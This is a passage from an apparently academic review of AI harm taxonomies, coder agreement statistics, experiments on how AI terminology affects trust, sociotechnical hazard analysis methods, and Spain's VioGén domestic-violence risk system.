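The repository is more useful for finding gaps. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and the narrowest covers one. Just two frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7 per cent mention risks from several AI systems interacting. A company could check its own list against the 24 subdomains to find omissions, but merging the frameworks won't reveal a risk that all of them omit.

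### Coding incidents

Incidents can reveal harms that nobody thought to list. AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), an independent project, keeps a public repository of incidents based on news stories, court documents and research. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) used the repository to develop a new set of terms when it held over 1,500 entries. By 2026 it had more than 2,200, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

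More than 25 volunteers worked on the taxonomy from June 2023. They surveyed about 50 people who used the repository, compared existing taxonomies, consulted human rights charters for their first definitions, and asked outside experts for comments. Between February and April 2024 they tested the draft in nine rounds. In each round, volunteers read incidents from the repository and used drop-down menus to label the harms they saw. The group then reviewed their disagreements and revised the definitions. In total, the volunteers made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents.

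The result has 69 specific harms in nine types:

| Type | Two of its specific harms |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Identity theft; loss of copyright |
| Physical | Bodily injury; property damage |
| Psychological | Addiction; radicalisation |
| Reputational | Defamation; loss of trust |
| Financial and business | Loss of livelihood; loss of opportunity |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Loss of benefits; loss of due process |
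| Societal and cultural | Damage to public health; chilling effect |
| Political and economic | (The type covers damage to political institutions and government services) |
| Environmental | (The type covers direct and indirect damage to the environment) |

Under these categories, a student who fails a course because of exam-monitoring software has lost an opportunity, while a driver whose account is closed because of a face check has lost earnings or a livelihood. Some definitions need work. Abercrombie and colleagues, for example, define "sexualisation" as sexual interest in a technology, but many coders would expect the word to cover a fake nude image of a classmate.

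Coders also mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm is actual if a public source explicitly states that it happened, and potential if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction in its AI Harm Framework, which also came out of coding incidents. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, CSET calls a harm that occurred a *harm event* and one that reasonably could have occurred a *harm issue*. Suppose a hospital's ranking leaves out a patient who is getting worse. It is a harm event if she dies because nobody checks on her, and a harm issue if a nurse happens to notice her in time, in which case the hospital can learn the same lesson without a death.

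CSET also separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones. Coders link each harm to the AI system involved and to whoever suffered it. The framework is meant for others to adapt, and the AI Incident Database, another public collection, uses a customised version.

Abercrombie and colleagues compare their nine types of harm with eight other taxonomies and find that CSET's lacks categories for autonomy, psychological and reputational harm. Such comparisons depend on how generously someone reads the other taxonomies. Their table does not mark "SHAS", apparently Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, as covering reputational harm, although Shelby and colleagues mention it under "diminished health and well-being".

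Researchers can code only the incidents that somebody reports. Companies have little reason to publicise their own failures, and if a victim tells a journalist about losing money but doesn't mention losing sleep, the incident will have no actual psychological harm on record. Repositories might also miss gradual harms, such as a fall in wages over time, because, as Shelby and colleagues point out, societal harms often don't come from any single incident.

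### Measuring agreement between coders

A taxonomy is only useful for counting harms if different people put the same incident in the same category. The simplest check is the share of cases on which two coders agree, but they would sometimes agree even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents and decide whether each one involved psychological harm.

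| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 incidents, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The first coder says yes 60 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. If they gave their answers at random but at these rates, both would say yes in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of cases and both would say no in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

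κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The correction matters most for rare harms. Suppose the coders look for a "chilling effect", where people censor themselves out of fear. Each coder finds it in five of the 100 incidents, but they agree on only one of these. Since they also agree that 91 incidents don't involve it, their observed agreement is 0.92. But the chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.16. In a taxonomy with 69 specific harms, most harms will be absent from most incidents, so the plain percentage of agreement would make almost any definition look clear.

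Kappa in this form compares two coders. Abercrombie and colleagues had many, so they used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is interpreted on the same scale as kappa. The researchers' annotation tool calculates alpha for every incident, and the volunteers used low scores to find definitions that needed changing. The researchers expect the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improves, but they don't publish its value.

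The other projects give no comparable figure. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people code each risk, and say they have not tested whether outsiders could use their categories consistently. Shelby and colleagues had two people record the data independently but give no measure of agreement in their main text, partly because their method assumes that a researcher's standpoint affects the interpretation, and they treated disagreements as something to discuss. Neither Abercrombie and colleagues nor Golpayegani and colleagues mention a figure when they describe CSET's framework.

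Harm taxonomies are meant to be shared, but they have a poor record of reporting how well the people applying them agree. Dönmez and Falenska did publish kappa scores for their students, though the students had much simpler questions to answer.

A high alpha for the AIAAIC taxonomy could overstate how clear its definitions are. The volunteers who tested the definitions had also written them, and after months of meetings they may have agreed on things that the definitions don't say. They also revised the wording to fix disagreements over particular incidents, so a fair test would need new incidents and new coders. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group has tried the taxonomy yet. Even among new coders, agreement wouldn't prove that they were right, since people with similar backgrounds can overlook the same harm.

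### One arrest in two taxonomies

Coders can also agree perfectly within each taxonomy and still produce records that don't match across the two. Abercrombie and colleagues mention wrongful arrests made possible by flawed facial recognition. In an invented example, software matches footage of a shop thief to the driving licence photo of a Black man who has never been to the shop. Police arrest him at work, and he spends six days in jail before his lawyer proves that he was elsewhere. He loses a week's pay and tells a newspaper that his colleagues no longer trust him. The newspaper also reports that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces.

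| What happened | AIAAIC | Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| He spends six days in jail | Human rights: loss of liberty and security | Societal: political and civic harm |
| He loses a week's pay | Financial: loss of earnings | Allocative: economic loss |
| His colleagues stop trusting him | Reputational: loss of trust | Interpersonal: diminished well-being |
| The software is worse with Black faces | Human rights: discrimination | Quality-of-service, with no obvious sub-type |

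The jail term shows the clearest disagreement. Under AIAAIC's terms, it is a harm to one man, who lost his liberty. Shelby and colleagues list wrongful arrest as a harm to society because they are interested in how these systems erode civil liberties. Both taxonomies have a "societal" type, so someone who combined a database using each taxonomy by matching type names would count this arrest as societal harm in one database but not the other. Shelby and colleagues also mention wrongful arrest elsewhere as a possible result of classifying people without letting them identify themselves, so even two coders using only their taxonomy might classify it differently.

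Whether the lost pay fits both taxonomies depends on who the man is. AIAAIC's coders would record a loss of earnings for anyone, but Shelby and colleagues define allocative harms as occurring when a system withholds something from historically marginalised groups. If the software had picked out a white man, he would have lost the same week's pay, and it is not clear where a coder using their taxonomy should put it. AIAAIC's terms would therefore be more useful to a lawyer working out compensation, and Shelby and colleagues' to someone investigating whether the police force's mistakes follow a racial pattern.

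The last row is hard to classify under both schemes. An AIAAIC coder could mark discrimination as actual only if the newspaper explicitly reported that it happened in this case, and a general error rate may support no more than "potential". For Shelby and colleagues, quality-of-service harms mostly happen to people using a system that fails them, and the sub-types are alienation, extra effort and loss of the service's benefits. The arrested man never used the software and probably wanted no service from it, so his case is hard to place in this category.

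Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy has no subdomain for the arrest. The closest subdomains, "unequal performance across groups" and "overreliance and unsafe use", describe how the arrest came about.

### General terms and local harms

All these taxonomies are meant to work in any setting. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) argues that this makes them too general to use. A setting's values and norms help determine what counts as harm there and how bad it is, so someone who applies a general category may misjudge both.

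Kennedy and Vargas Campos borrow their remedy from the anthropology of human rights. The legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry used *vernacularization* for the process by which a community takes up an outside principle, such as one in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and applies it in terms that make sense locally. Kennedy and Vargas Campos distinguish this from translation, in which specialists look for the local equivalent of a fixed term and the community receives the result. In vernacularization, the community works out the local terms itself and may change the principle in the process.

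Kennedy and Vargas Campos use misinformation in education as their example. In a general taxonomy, misinformation is harmful because it gives people false beliefs. They identify four features of education that change this account: it has its own norms of privacy, it depends on trust in teaching, people learn from each other, and its goal is for students to transform themselves and society. They rewrite the category as "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms". A student who learns something false from an AI tutor builds up a "learning debt", may fail a class, and may be punished by her parents or barred from a club. Her relationship with her teacher may also suffer. The teacher could end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for the system's errors.

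A school could act on this list more easily than on "misinformation". It might, for example, check an AI tutor's errors before deciding that a student or a teacher has failed. But the list doesn't quite follow the method. The two researchers say communities have to drive vernacularization, yet they produced this version themselves by applying theories of education, and they present it only as "one plausible result". Teachers and students might have produced a different list, and many parents would probably put exam results ahead of social transformation. Education is also a very large "local" setting, and the researchers note that policies on AI can differ from one school to the next.

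They acknowledge that the work takes time and money, and that communities researchers have treated badly before may not want to take part. They also accept that general taxonomies have important uses in framing law and policy, and don't want to replace them.

The makers of general taxonomies would reply that people need common categories to compare places. If 40 schools each describe harm in their own words, a ministry can't tell whether "learning debt" in one is the same problem as "lost trust" in another, or whether either is getting more common. Abercrombie and colleagues want charities to be able to spot the same harm across systems, countries and cultures. A parent whose school dismisses her complaint as a one-off has a much better case if she can show that 30 other schools have recorded the same problem.

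The comparison with human rights also supports general terms in a way that Kennedy and Vargas Campos don't discuss. People often appeal to human rights against the norms of their own community. Kennedy and Vargas Campos observe that schools tolerate more surveillance by those in charge than society does. If a school's staff wrote its list of harms, they might leave out constant monitoring because everyone there is used to it. A student who objects would then need the general category "privacy loss" because it doesn't come from her school.

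Still, part of the objection is hard to answer, because the general taxonomies are narrower than they look. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs favours Western perspectives. Only one of the AIAAIC paper's 16 authors gives an affiliation outside Europe and North America. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single sector or location, so a list of harms that teachers drew up for their own schools would be ineligible for the repository, even if it were excellent.

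An organisation can keep both kinds of term by recording the local one and linking it to a general category. A school could record "learning debt" in its own files and report it to the ministry as a loss of opportunity. Shelby and colleagues designed their taxonomy in layers, so that an engineer can add detail under a sub-type while a policy team uses only the broad heading. Abercrombie and colleagues expect most new entries to be specific harms within their nine existing types.

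Linking a local term to a standard heading can lose some of its meaning. Shelby and colleagues list differential pricing as an economic loss, so a coder would probably put the Chinese term "big data swindling" there. That would let a regulator compare it with price discrimination elsewhere, but economic loss is a type of allocative harm, which is about disadvantaged groups, and the apps overcharged loyal customers. Two schools could also link the same local term to different headings, one choosing loss of opportunity and the other "information degradation", which AIAAIC classes as a societal harm. The ministry could at least measure this disagreement by asking two people to link the same 100 complaints independently and calculating kappa.

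## What happens when people work with these terms

Even if two coders agree on the right heading for every complaint, the vocabulary may not change what people notice or decide. Psychologists can test whether it does by giving people the same description with a word changed. Safety researchers have applied whole vocabularies to real projects and recorded what they found. The psychology experiments have better controls, but they vary the words for the machine, such as "algorithm" or "AI", and not the words for the people around it.

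### Ten names for a system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) starts from the inconsistent naming of software in its own field. Researchers who study how people react to automated decisions have called the software an algorithm, a robot, a computer program and many other things, often telling participants little else about it. If the name affects participants' answers, two studies can disagree simply because they used different names.

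For their first experiment, they recruited 397 people online, most of them from the United Kingdom. Each participant saw one of ten terms, with no description of a particular system, and rated it on six properties. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than "automated system", less controllable than "computer program" and more humanlike than most of the other terms. They also rated it as more competent than "machine learning", although most of what companies now sell as AI is machine learning.

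The choice of term explained 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar people found the thing described and 36 per cent of the variation in how tangible they found it. For the other four properties, it explained between 11 and 18 per cent. The two large figures are less impressive than they look because participants had no system to judge and were partly reporting what the words mean. For example, a computer is a physical object and an algorithm isn't, so rating "computer" as more tangible only requires understanding the word.

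Participants then rated whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Their ratings depended heavily on the task but did not differ significantly between terms. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as "not a human".

The second experiment was closer to a real case. Its 622 participants read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system told him which part of a factory's machinery to check, and in the other, it evaluated his performance at a customer service centre by analysing his calls. The stories came from an earlier study by Lee, who had called the system an "algorithm". Langer and colleagues used that term and five others, with "a manager" as a comparison. Average ratings varied between the six terms as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7:

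| What the system did | Fairness, lowest to highest | Trust, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated Chris's calls | 3.00 to 4.05 | 2.48 to 3.67 |
| Assigned him maintenance work | 5.56 to 5.91 | 4.60 to 5.28 |

The name shifted ratings by about a point when the system evaluated a person, Chris, and by less when it assigned maintenance work. The task mattered more than the name, since even the worst-rated term for assigning work scored higher than the best-rated term for evaluating Chris. "Sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings for evaluation and the worst for assignment, so a company couldn't rely on one flattering name for all its products.

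Langer and colleagues measured fairness and trust with a single question each. The term had no significant effect on a seven-question scale of procedural justice. They suggest that differences between the questions may have cancelled out. That is possible, but an effect found with a single question is somewhat suspect when it doesn't appear on the longer scale.

The researchers also argue that wording can determine whether a study replicates. Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues found the same for "computer program" and "robot", but for the other four terms people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so wording can't explain why the two studies got different results for it. The difference may have been chance, since only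 about 45 people read each version.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were not representative, that they tested only English terms and that they measured opinions, not behaviour. No participant had to follow a system's advice or decide whether to check it. The researchers also expect the name to matter less once people know how developers built and tested a system. If so, people who describe a deployment fully have less reason to worry about whether to call the software "AI".

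### Machines that "know" and "decide"

Many critics worry that language that makes software sound like a person, such as saying a program "knows" or "decides", will lead readers to overestimate the software and rely on it too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested part of this worry on 954 people in two rounds.

They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each product, all under 80 words. Participants saw every pair, with one product, picked at random, described in humanlike language and the other in plain language. For each pair, they chose the product they would trust more for themselves, or the one they thought would give its users better output. Some participants answered both questions.

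The humanlike descriptions presented a product as thinking ("believe"), acting on its own ("choose"), having biological parts ("neurons") or communicating ("tell"). Overall, people were no more likely to pick the humanlike description, but recommender systems and personal assistants described as thinking were an exception in the first round. Inie and colleagues' counts for personal trust add up to 363 of 642 choices, or 57 per cent, for the humanlike version.

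Each kind of language had been paired with particular products, so the products themselves could have produced a result like this. Inie and colleagues therefore paired each kind of language with different products in the second round. They conclude that the combination of product and language matters more than whether a description is humanlike. Participants' explanations also suggest this, since they wrote about choosing the lesser of two evils or about how much was at stake. Age was the only personal characteristic associated with a preference for either kind of description.

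These results are evidence against a simple rule that humanlike words increase trust, but they don't show that such words are harmless. Participants compared two products side by side and used neither. A patient using a skin-checking app has read only one description and has to decide whether to see a doctor as well. She might have no preference between an app that "recognises" moles and one that "calculates a probability", and still be less likely to see a doctor after using the first. Critics who fear over-reliance are mainly worried about that decision.

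The two sets of experiments are compatible. Langer and colleagues found effects when people were given little more than a name, while Inie and colleagues found no general effect when people were given a short account of what the product did. The comparison is loose because Langer's group changed nouns, Inie's group changed whole descriptions, and the two groups asked different questions.

### How the press and professionals describe AI

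Outside an experiment, people hear many descriptions of AI at once. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analyses these descriptions in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The researchers used software to group the texts into topics, then discussed the topics with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after public interest in AI had surged.

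People disagree about how developers make AI. Some picture experts designing it from the top down, while others picture abilities emerging as developers add computing power. People also disagree about what an AI system is, with views ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind", and about how to use AI, especially whether to speed up or slow down its development. Professionals used these ways of framing AI to cope with practical difficulties, such as keeping up with the news, talking to people outside their field and deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society.

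The study describes how people talk and was not designed to test whether different words would lead to different decisions. It does suggest an obstacle to using a sociotechnical vocabulary. Judging by their headings, the three debates are about how the technology works, what it is and how fast it should advance. The terms "deployer" and "AI subject" have no obvious place in them, even though they could help with the question of responsibility, which the professionals struggled with.

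Johnson and Verdicchio, whom Anthis and colleagues cite, had already proposed treating an AI system as including human actors as well as computational artefacts. They warned that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of the people who drive a technology for the autonomy of the machine. Anthis and colleagues expect nuanced positions to be hard to promote when people default to familiar frames. A newspaper can print "the AI rejected her", but an accurate account of what the provider, deployer and user each decided might need a paragraph.

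### Hazard analysis on three real projects

To find out what sociotechnical terms add, somebody has to use them on a system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the vocabulary of STPA, with its hazards, controllers and feedback, to three kinds of AI:

- **An early warning system for premature babies.** A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before doctors suspect it. The model was running in the background for research, and doctors did not yet use its warnings.
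- **An insulin program.** Researchers in Canada are developing a program that learns how much insulin each diabetic patient needs. It would control an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose.
- **Image generators.** These programs turn written prompts into pictures, which some film-makers use to sketch scenes for clients.

Rismani, the lead author, did the analyses, and her co-authors reviewed them. For the insulin program, she met with two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she drew on eight interviews and workshops with 15 artists. So the developers and artists supplied the facts but did not work with the vocabulary.

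Drawing the control structure for the sepsis model raised the question of whether doctors would have to act on its alarms, which the hospital would need to settle before using the model. An alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the system is in effect a controller above them. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions. An accuracy test would give the same result for each, but a doctor who must act on a false alarm may have to give a baby antibiotics she would otherwise have withheld, and these have harmful side effects.

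The analysis of the training data listed a subtler hazard. The data might contain information that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a particular test when they suspect sepsis, a model could learn to treat the order as a sign of sepsis. It would score well on past records but be no use as an early warning, because it would flag sepsis only after a doctor had suspected it.

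Machine-learning researchers already call this "label leakage". STPA added a possible organisational cause, which is that the people preparing the data may never have asked doctors what the records meant. The remedy could then include a meeting between the two groups as well as a check on the data.

Rismani and colleagues found the most organisational problems in the image generators. In the stage where a company prepares its training data, they found 22 unsafe control actions, many of them between the product team and the team responsible for ethics and safety. In one scenario, the safety team has too many reviews to do and sends its data-filtering requirements too late, so the product team uses old filters and harmful pictures end up in the training data.

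The researchers based this plausible scenario on a typical arrangement they put together from interviews and public documents. They assumed which team was responsible for what, and did not observe the scenario at a particular company. Their analysis shows that people can use the vocabulary to describe an overloaded safety team as a cause of harm. It doesn't show how often that happens, or that anyone has hired more reviewers because of it.

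The researchers added a new kind of scenario to STPA after the same kind of problem recurred across the projects. In these scenarios, a system changes through retraining, updates or wider use, and its safeguards don't keep up. For example, the insulin program may change how it chooses doses while a patient is using it. Rismani and colleagues put this and their other adaptations into a guideline called PHASE ("Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems").

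### What got in the way

The vocabulary was part of the difficulty. Practitioners the team had consulted earlier liked the way STPA starts with harms and maps a complicated system. But product managers and engineers can find its original terms hard to use, which was one reason for writing PHASE. Even with the guideline, an analyst needs time and an overview of the whole project, which may be spread across several teams or companies. Rismani and colleagues expect few firms to adopt it unless managers value safety enough to pay for it.

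They also concede that "control" and "feedback" fit some relationships badly. Two doctors who discuss a case and decide together are not controlling each other. An analyst could draw each as a source of information for the other, but the diagram would leave out much of what affects how useful the conversation is, such as a junior doctor's reluctance to contradict a senior one.

Analysts can also leave people out of a diagram even when the vocabulary has terms for their roles. In the sepsis case, the researchers listed the babies' parents and the nurses as stakeholders. They thought both would probably be involved when doctors used the warnings, but left them out of the control diagram for simplicity. This is understandable in a first analysis, but a nurse may well be the first to see that a baby looks ill or that an alarm makes no sense.

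The worked example in the PHASE guideline has a similar weakness. It analyses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and lists the model's inability to predict this accurately as a hazard. In Leveson and Thomas's handbook, a fault in one component is a cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. The choice is defensible because Rismani and colleagues drew this system boundary around the model's development and analysed the judge's use of the model separately. But a team with time to analyse only one system could choose the model, check its accuracy and believe it had done a sociotechnical analysis.

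The first loss listed in the same example is the reputation of COMPAS's maker. The example does not list a defendant's loss of liberty separately, although "loss of justice" presumably covers it. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values affect the result, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds each do the analysis and compare their lists.

They claim that a test of the sepsis model alone would miss the danger of a doctor trusting or misreading an imperfect alarm. The argument is good but unproven, because the case studies didn't include a second team that tested the model alone. The team also tried the guideline on graduate students and in workshops, and revised it in response to comments. The revisions probably made it easier to follow, but comments on the wording can't show whether it helps people find more hazards.

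### A readiness check for public institutions

Hazard analysis assumes that somebody will use the system. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, May 2026) proposes a vocabulary, "Institutional Alignment Readiness", for describing whether the institution receiving a system can use it. All three authors work at an AI research centre in the Philippine Department of Education, and they draw on two projects in a large, unnamed public school system.

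One project estimates children's body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer those who may need help. The other analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. Both worked well enough technically to go further, and both stalled. Legara and colleagues sort the reasons into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What a reviewer would ask | What happened in the projects |
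|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can approve the system, and does it fit the staff's work? | The school calendar limited when the photograph team could collect data |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Do the data represent the people concerned, and can the institution obtain them? | The speech project replaced an earlier one that had no usable data |
| Human oversight capacity | Can qualified staff review the results and act on them? | Both projects needed somewhere to refer the children they identified |
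| Fiscal sustainability | Who will pay for maintenance and retraining after the pilot? | Reviewers wanted the speech project to have a plan for surviving a change of leadership |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | Is the use legal, and can people challenge the results? | The photograph project needed a legal basis for sharing data about children's health |

The photograph project shows how much of the work can lie outside the model. The team visited a school, collected data and had an early version within two months. Getting access to more schools then took over six months, because each site required its own approvals. A developer who reported only the model's accuracy would have badly misled the ministry about when it could use the system.

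Reviewers use the vocabulary to decide whether a system is ready for internal checks, a limited pilot, wider use or none of these. If it is unclear whether schools may share the data, the project might have to stop, while a shortage of trained staff might justify a small pilot with closer supervision. The vocabulary doesn't produce a score out of 100, which would be less useful because a large budget could offset a legal violation in the total.

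Legara and colleagues have not tested the instrument. They derived the five dimensions from the two projects, so the dimensions should be expected to fit them, and they acknowledge that the cases are not a validated predictive study. They nevertheless claim that each dimension is "independently necessary". Two stalled projects can't establish this. Legara and colleagues would also need to check whether any projects reached wide use without, say, a secure budget. A fair test would be to rate new projects before their rollout and then follow what happened to them.

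They also left out public trust, because they limited the dimensions to things that a project team can assess and change. The instrument includes questions about consent, stigma and ways to challenge a result. But if a school system had its approvals, staff and money in order and many parents still objected to anyone photographing their children, none of the five headings would make that objection a reason to stop.

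### Two methods on one system

None of this work shows whether people do better with a sociotechnical vocabulary than with a technical one, which would require trying both on the same system. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) came close to such a comparison with the image generators that Rismani later used as a case for PHASE.

The researchers compared STPA with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an engineering method from the 1940s. An analyst using FMEA divides a system into components or steps, lists the ways each could fail, and scores each failure by urgency. They applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image generator with other models, and using the generator to make art. They followed the standard procedures and didn't adapt either method to look for social or ethical problems.

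Both methods uncovered such problems anyway. According to the PHASE guideline, Rismani and colleagues found STPA more structured than the other method and better at identifying hazards that come from how a company organises its work. The study's design makes this only weak evidence for the sociotechnical vocabulary.

The same person led all six analyses, so she could use what she learned about the image generators with one method when she applied the other. She also had the interviews and the artists' workshops for both. In part of the workshops, a researcher had asked the artists to discuss a taxonomy of sociotechnical harms. The FMEA analyses therefore started from material that a purely technical team might never have collected, which could explain why they found social problems too. The researchers also applied FMEA to people's workflows as well as to software, so it was hardly a narrowly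 technical vocabulary.

A better comparison would separate the words from the person and from the information. Suppose a hospital has used a patient-ranking model for three years, and its records show 20 hazards that came to light in that time. Ten were faults in the model or its data, and ten came from how staff used it. Researchers could give many analysts the same documents from before the launch and assign each analyst at random to one of three groups:

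- One group would work with technical terms, such as accuracy, robustness and bias.
- Another would work with STPA's terms.
- A third would get no special vocabulary, only an instruction in plain English to think about the staff and patients as well as the model.

The plain-English group is needed because any benefit of STPA might come simply from reminding analysts to consider the nurses. If this group did as well as the STPA group, a hospital could skip the training. Including faults in the model as well as problems on the ward would make the comparison fair to the technical terms and show whether analysts who concentrate on the ward overlook a broken model.

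Judges who didn't know which group each analyst was in would then count how many of the 20 hazards each list contained. They would also have to assess any listed hazards that weren't in the records, since some might be real dangers the hospital had been lucky to avoid. Two judges should mark each list independently so the researchers could report how well the judges agreed.

The number of analysts depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the technical group finds 8 of the 20 hazards on average and the STPA group finds 11, and that the standard deviation between analysts is 4 hazards. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need about

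*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 3² ≈ 28 analysts,

or 84 in total. In the 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage. At that rate, 84 analysts would need 840 to 1,008 hours, plus training. This is about half a working year for one person, which is a lot for a small research group but not for a health ministry or a large AI company.

Counting hazards would not show what the hospital does about them, so the researchers could also give each list to a ward manager with a fixed budget and ask what she would change. If the STPA lists were longer but the managers responded to every list by asking the supplier for a more accurate model, the vocabulary would have changed what the analysts noticed without changing what happened to the patients.

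## One police risk system described in each vocabulary

Describing one real system in each vocabulary is easier than running the experiment, and it shows which facts each vocabulary has terms for. It can't replace the experiment, because whoever writes the second description has already learned from the first. Spain's VioGén, which police use to estimate whether a man will attack his partner or former partner again, is a good candidate because official rules, an outside audit and press reports all cover it.

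### What VioGén does

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry's police branch. The current platform, VioGén-2, has run since October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). A new protocol for using it took effect in mid-2025.

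When police learn of a possible attack on a woman, an officer fills in a form of risk indicators, such as threats, jealousy or addiction, and marks each "yes", "no" or "don't know". The woman doesn't fill it in herself. The software then assigns a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. An officer who has evidence that the form doesn't capture can raise the level but not lower it.

Each level has compulsory protection measures. At the low level these are mostly information: emergency numbers, a 24-hour police contact, advice about a mobile alarm service and referral to support services. Higher levels add more measures. Police must reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within seven days and medium-risk cases within 30 days. The limit for low-risk cases is 60 days, or 90 if no court has imposed measures on the man.

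The best-known failure is the death of Lobna Hemid in Madrid in 2022. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated her low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent one night in custody and stabbed her to death seven weeks later. The same article reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* called an earlier version the best device available.

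Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) is the fullest outside account of the scoring, but the ministry never gave the auditors its data, so they worked from published research, a public record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners, and interviews. Their figures describe versions before VioGén-2, so some may no longer apply.

### In technical terms

Eticas and the researchers it cites have published most of this description. The audited version used 35 indicators as inputs. The software gave each one a weight, added up the weights of those present and compared the total with fixed cut-offs. In an earlier version of the form, the total could range from 0 to about 77. A total above 21.9 was medium risk, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme.

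To set the weights, the developers took 3,907 cases from late 2015 and followed them until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60 per cent of the cases and checked it on the rest.

A second scale, added in 2019, is meant to identify cases that could end in homicide. Its reported specificity is 0.60, which means that it flags 40 per cent of the women whose partners will not kill them. The audit gives its sensitivity as .084, presumably a misprint for 0.84. Suppose that men will kill 20 women out of 100,000. At those rates, the scale would flag about 17 of the 20, along with 39,992 others. That many false positives is acceptable for a flag whose main effect is to prompt a judge to consider a further assessment, but far too many for deciding who gets a bodyguard.

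People most want to know how often VioGén gives a low rating to a woman in danger. ABC News reports that Eticas found 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 whose rating had been medium, low or negligible. Those three levels held 99 per cent of active cases in 2021, all but about 590 of 69,469, so even a scale that ranked women quite well could leave most of the deaths outside its top two levels, high and extreme. To judge the scale, an analyst would need to know what share of the women at each level were later attacked by their partners.

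Even that would cover only the attacks police heard about. As Eticas points out, the records show rearrests and reconvictions, not repeat violence itself. A woman who stops calling the police because they didn't help the first time looks the same in the data as a woman who is safe.

The technical remedies are new weights, a new validation study or a different model. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) proposes an algorithm that learns from past violent episodes, though it would still have to learn from incomplete records. The ministry has ruled out such an algorithm for now, since under the 2025 protocol the software doesn't learn or change its cut-offs as police use it.

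### In Hard Choices terms

This report bases its description on the protocol and the audit. Better data can help answer the factual question of whether a particular man will attack again, but no amount of data about him can settle how much danger entitles his wife to a police guard. That question is about norms, and it is indeterminate without an agreed standard.

The developers had to answer it anyway when they set the cut-offs. According to Eticas, they used three criteria for the earlier form. The lowest cut-off should miss few dangerous cases, most grave cases should be rated medium or higher, and the number of cases in each category should suit the resources available for protection. The third criterion means that a woman's risk level depended partly on how many officers Spain had. Some rationing is unavoidable, but a woman told she is at "low risk" has no way of knowing that the rating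 partly reflects a shortage of officers.

The 2025 protocol abolished a fifth level, "not appreciated", because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. Women who would have been placed there now count as "low", which the ministry defines relative to the average woman among victims, not the general population. The new label is less misleading. But in 2021 the two bottom levels together held 87 per cent of active cases, and renaming one of them doesn't settle what protection those women should get.

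The system's purpose is also disputed. Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, contrasts preventing violence with predicting risk. A state that has promised to prevent violence owes something to every woman who reports it, whereas a prediction is useful mainly for deciding which of them can do without help.

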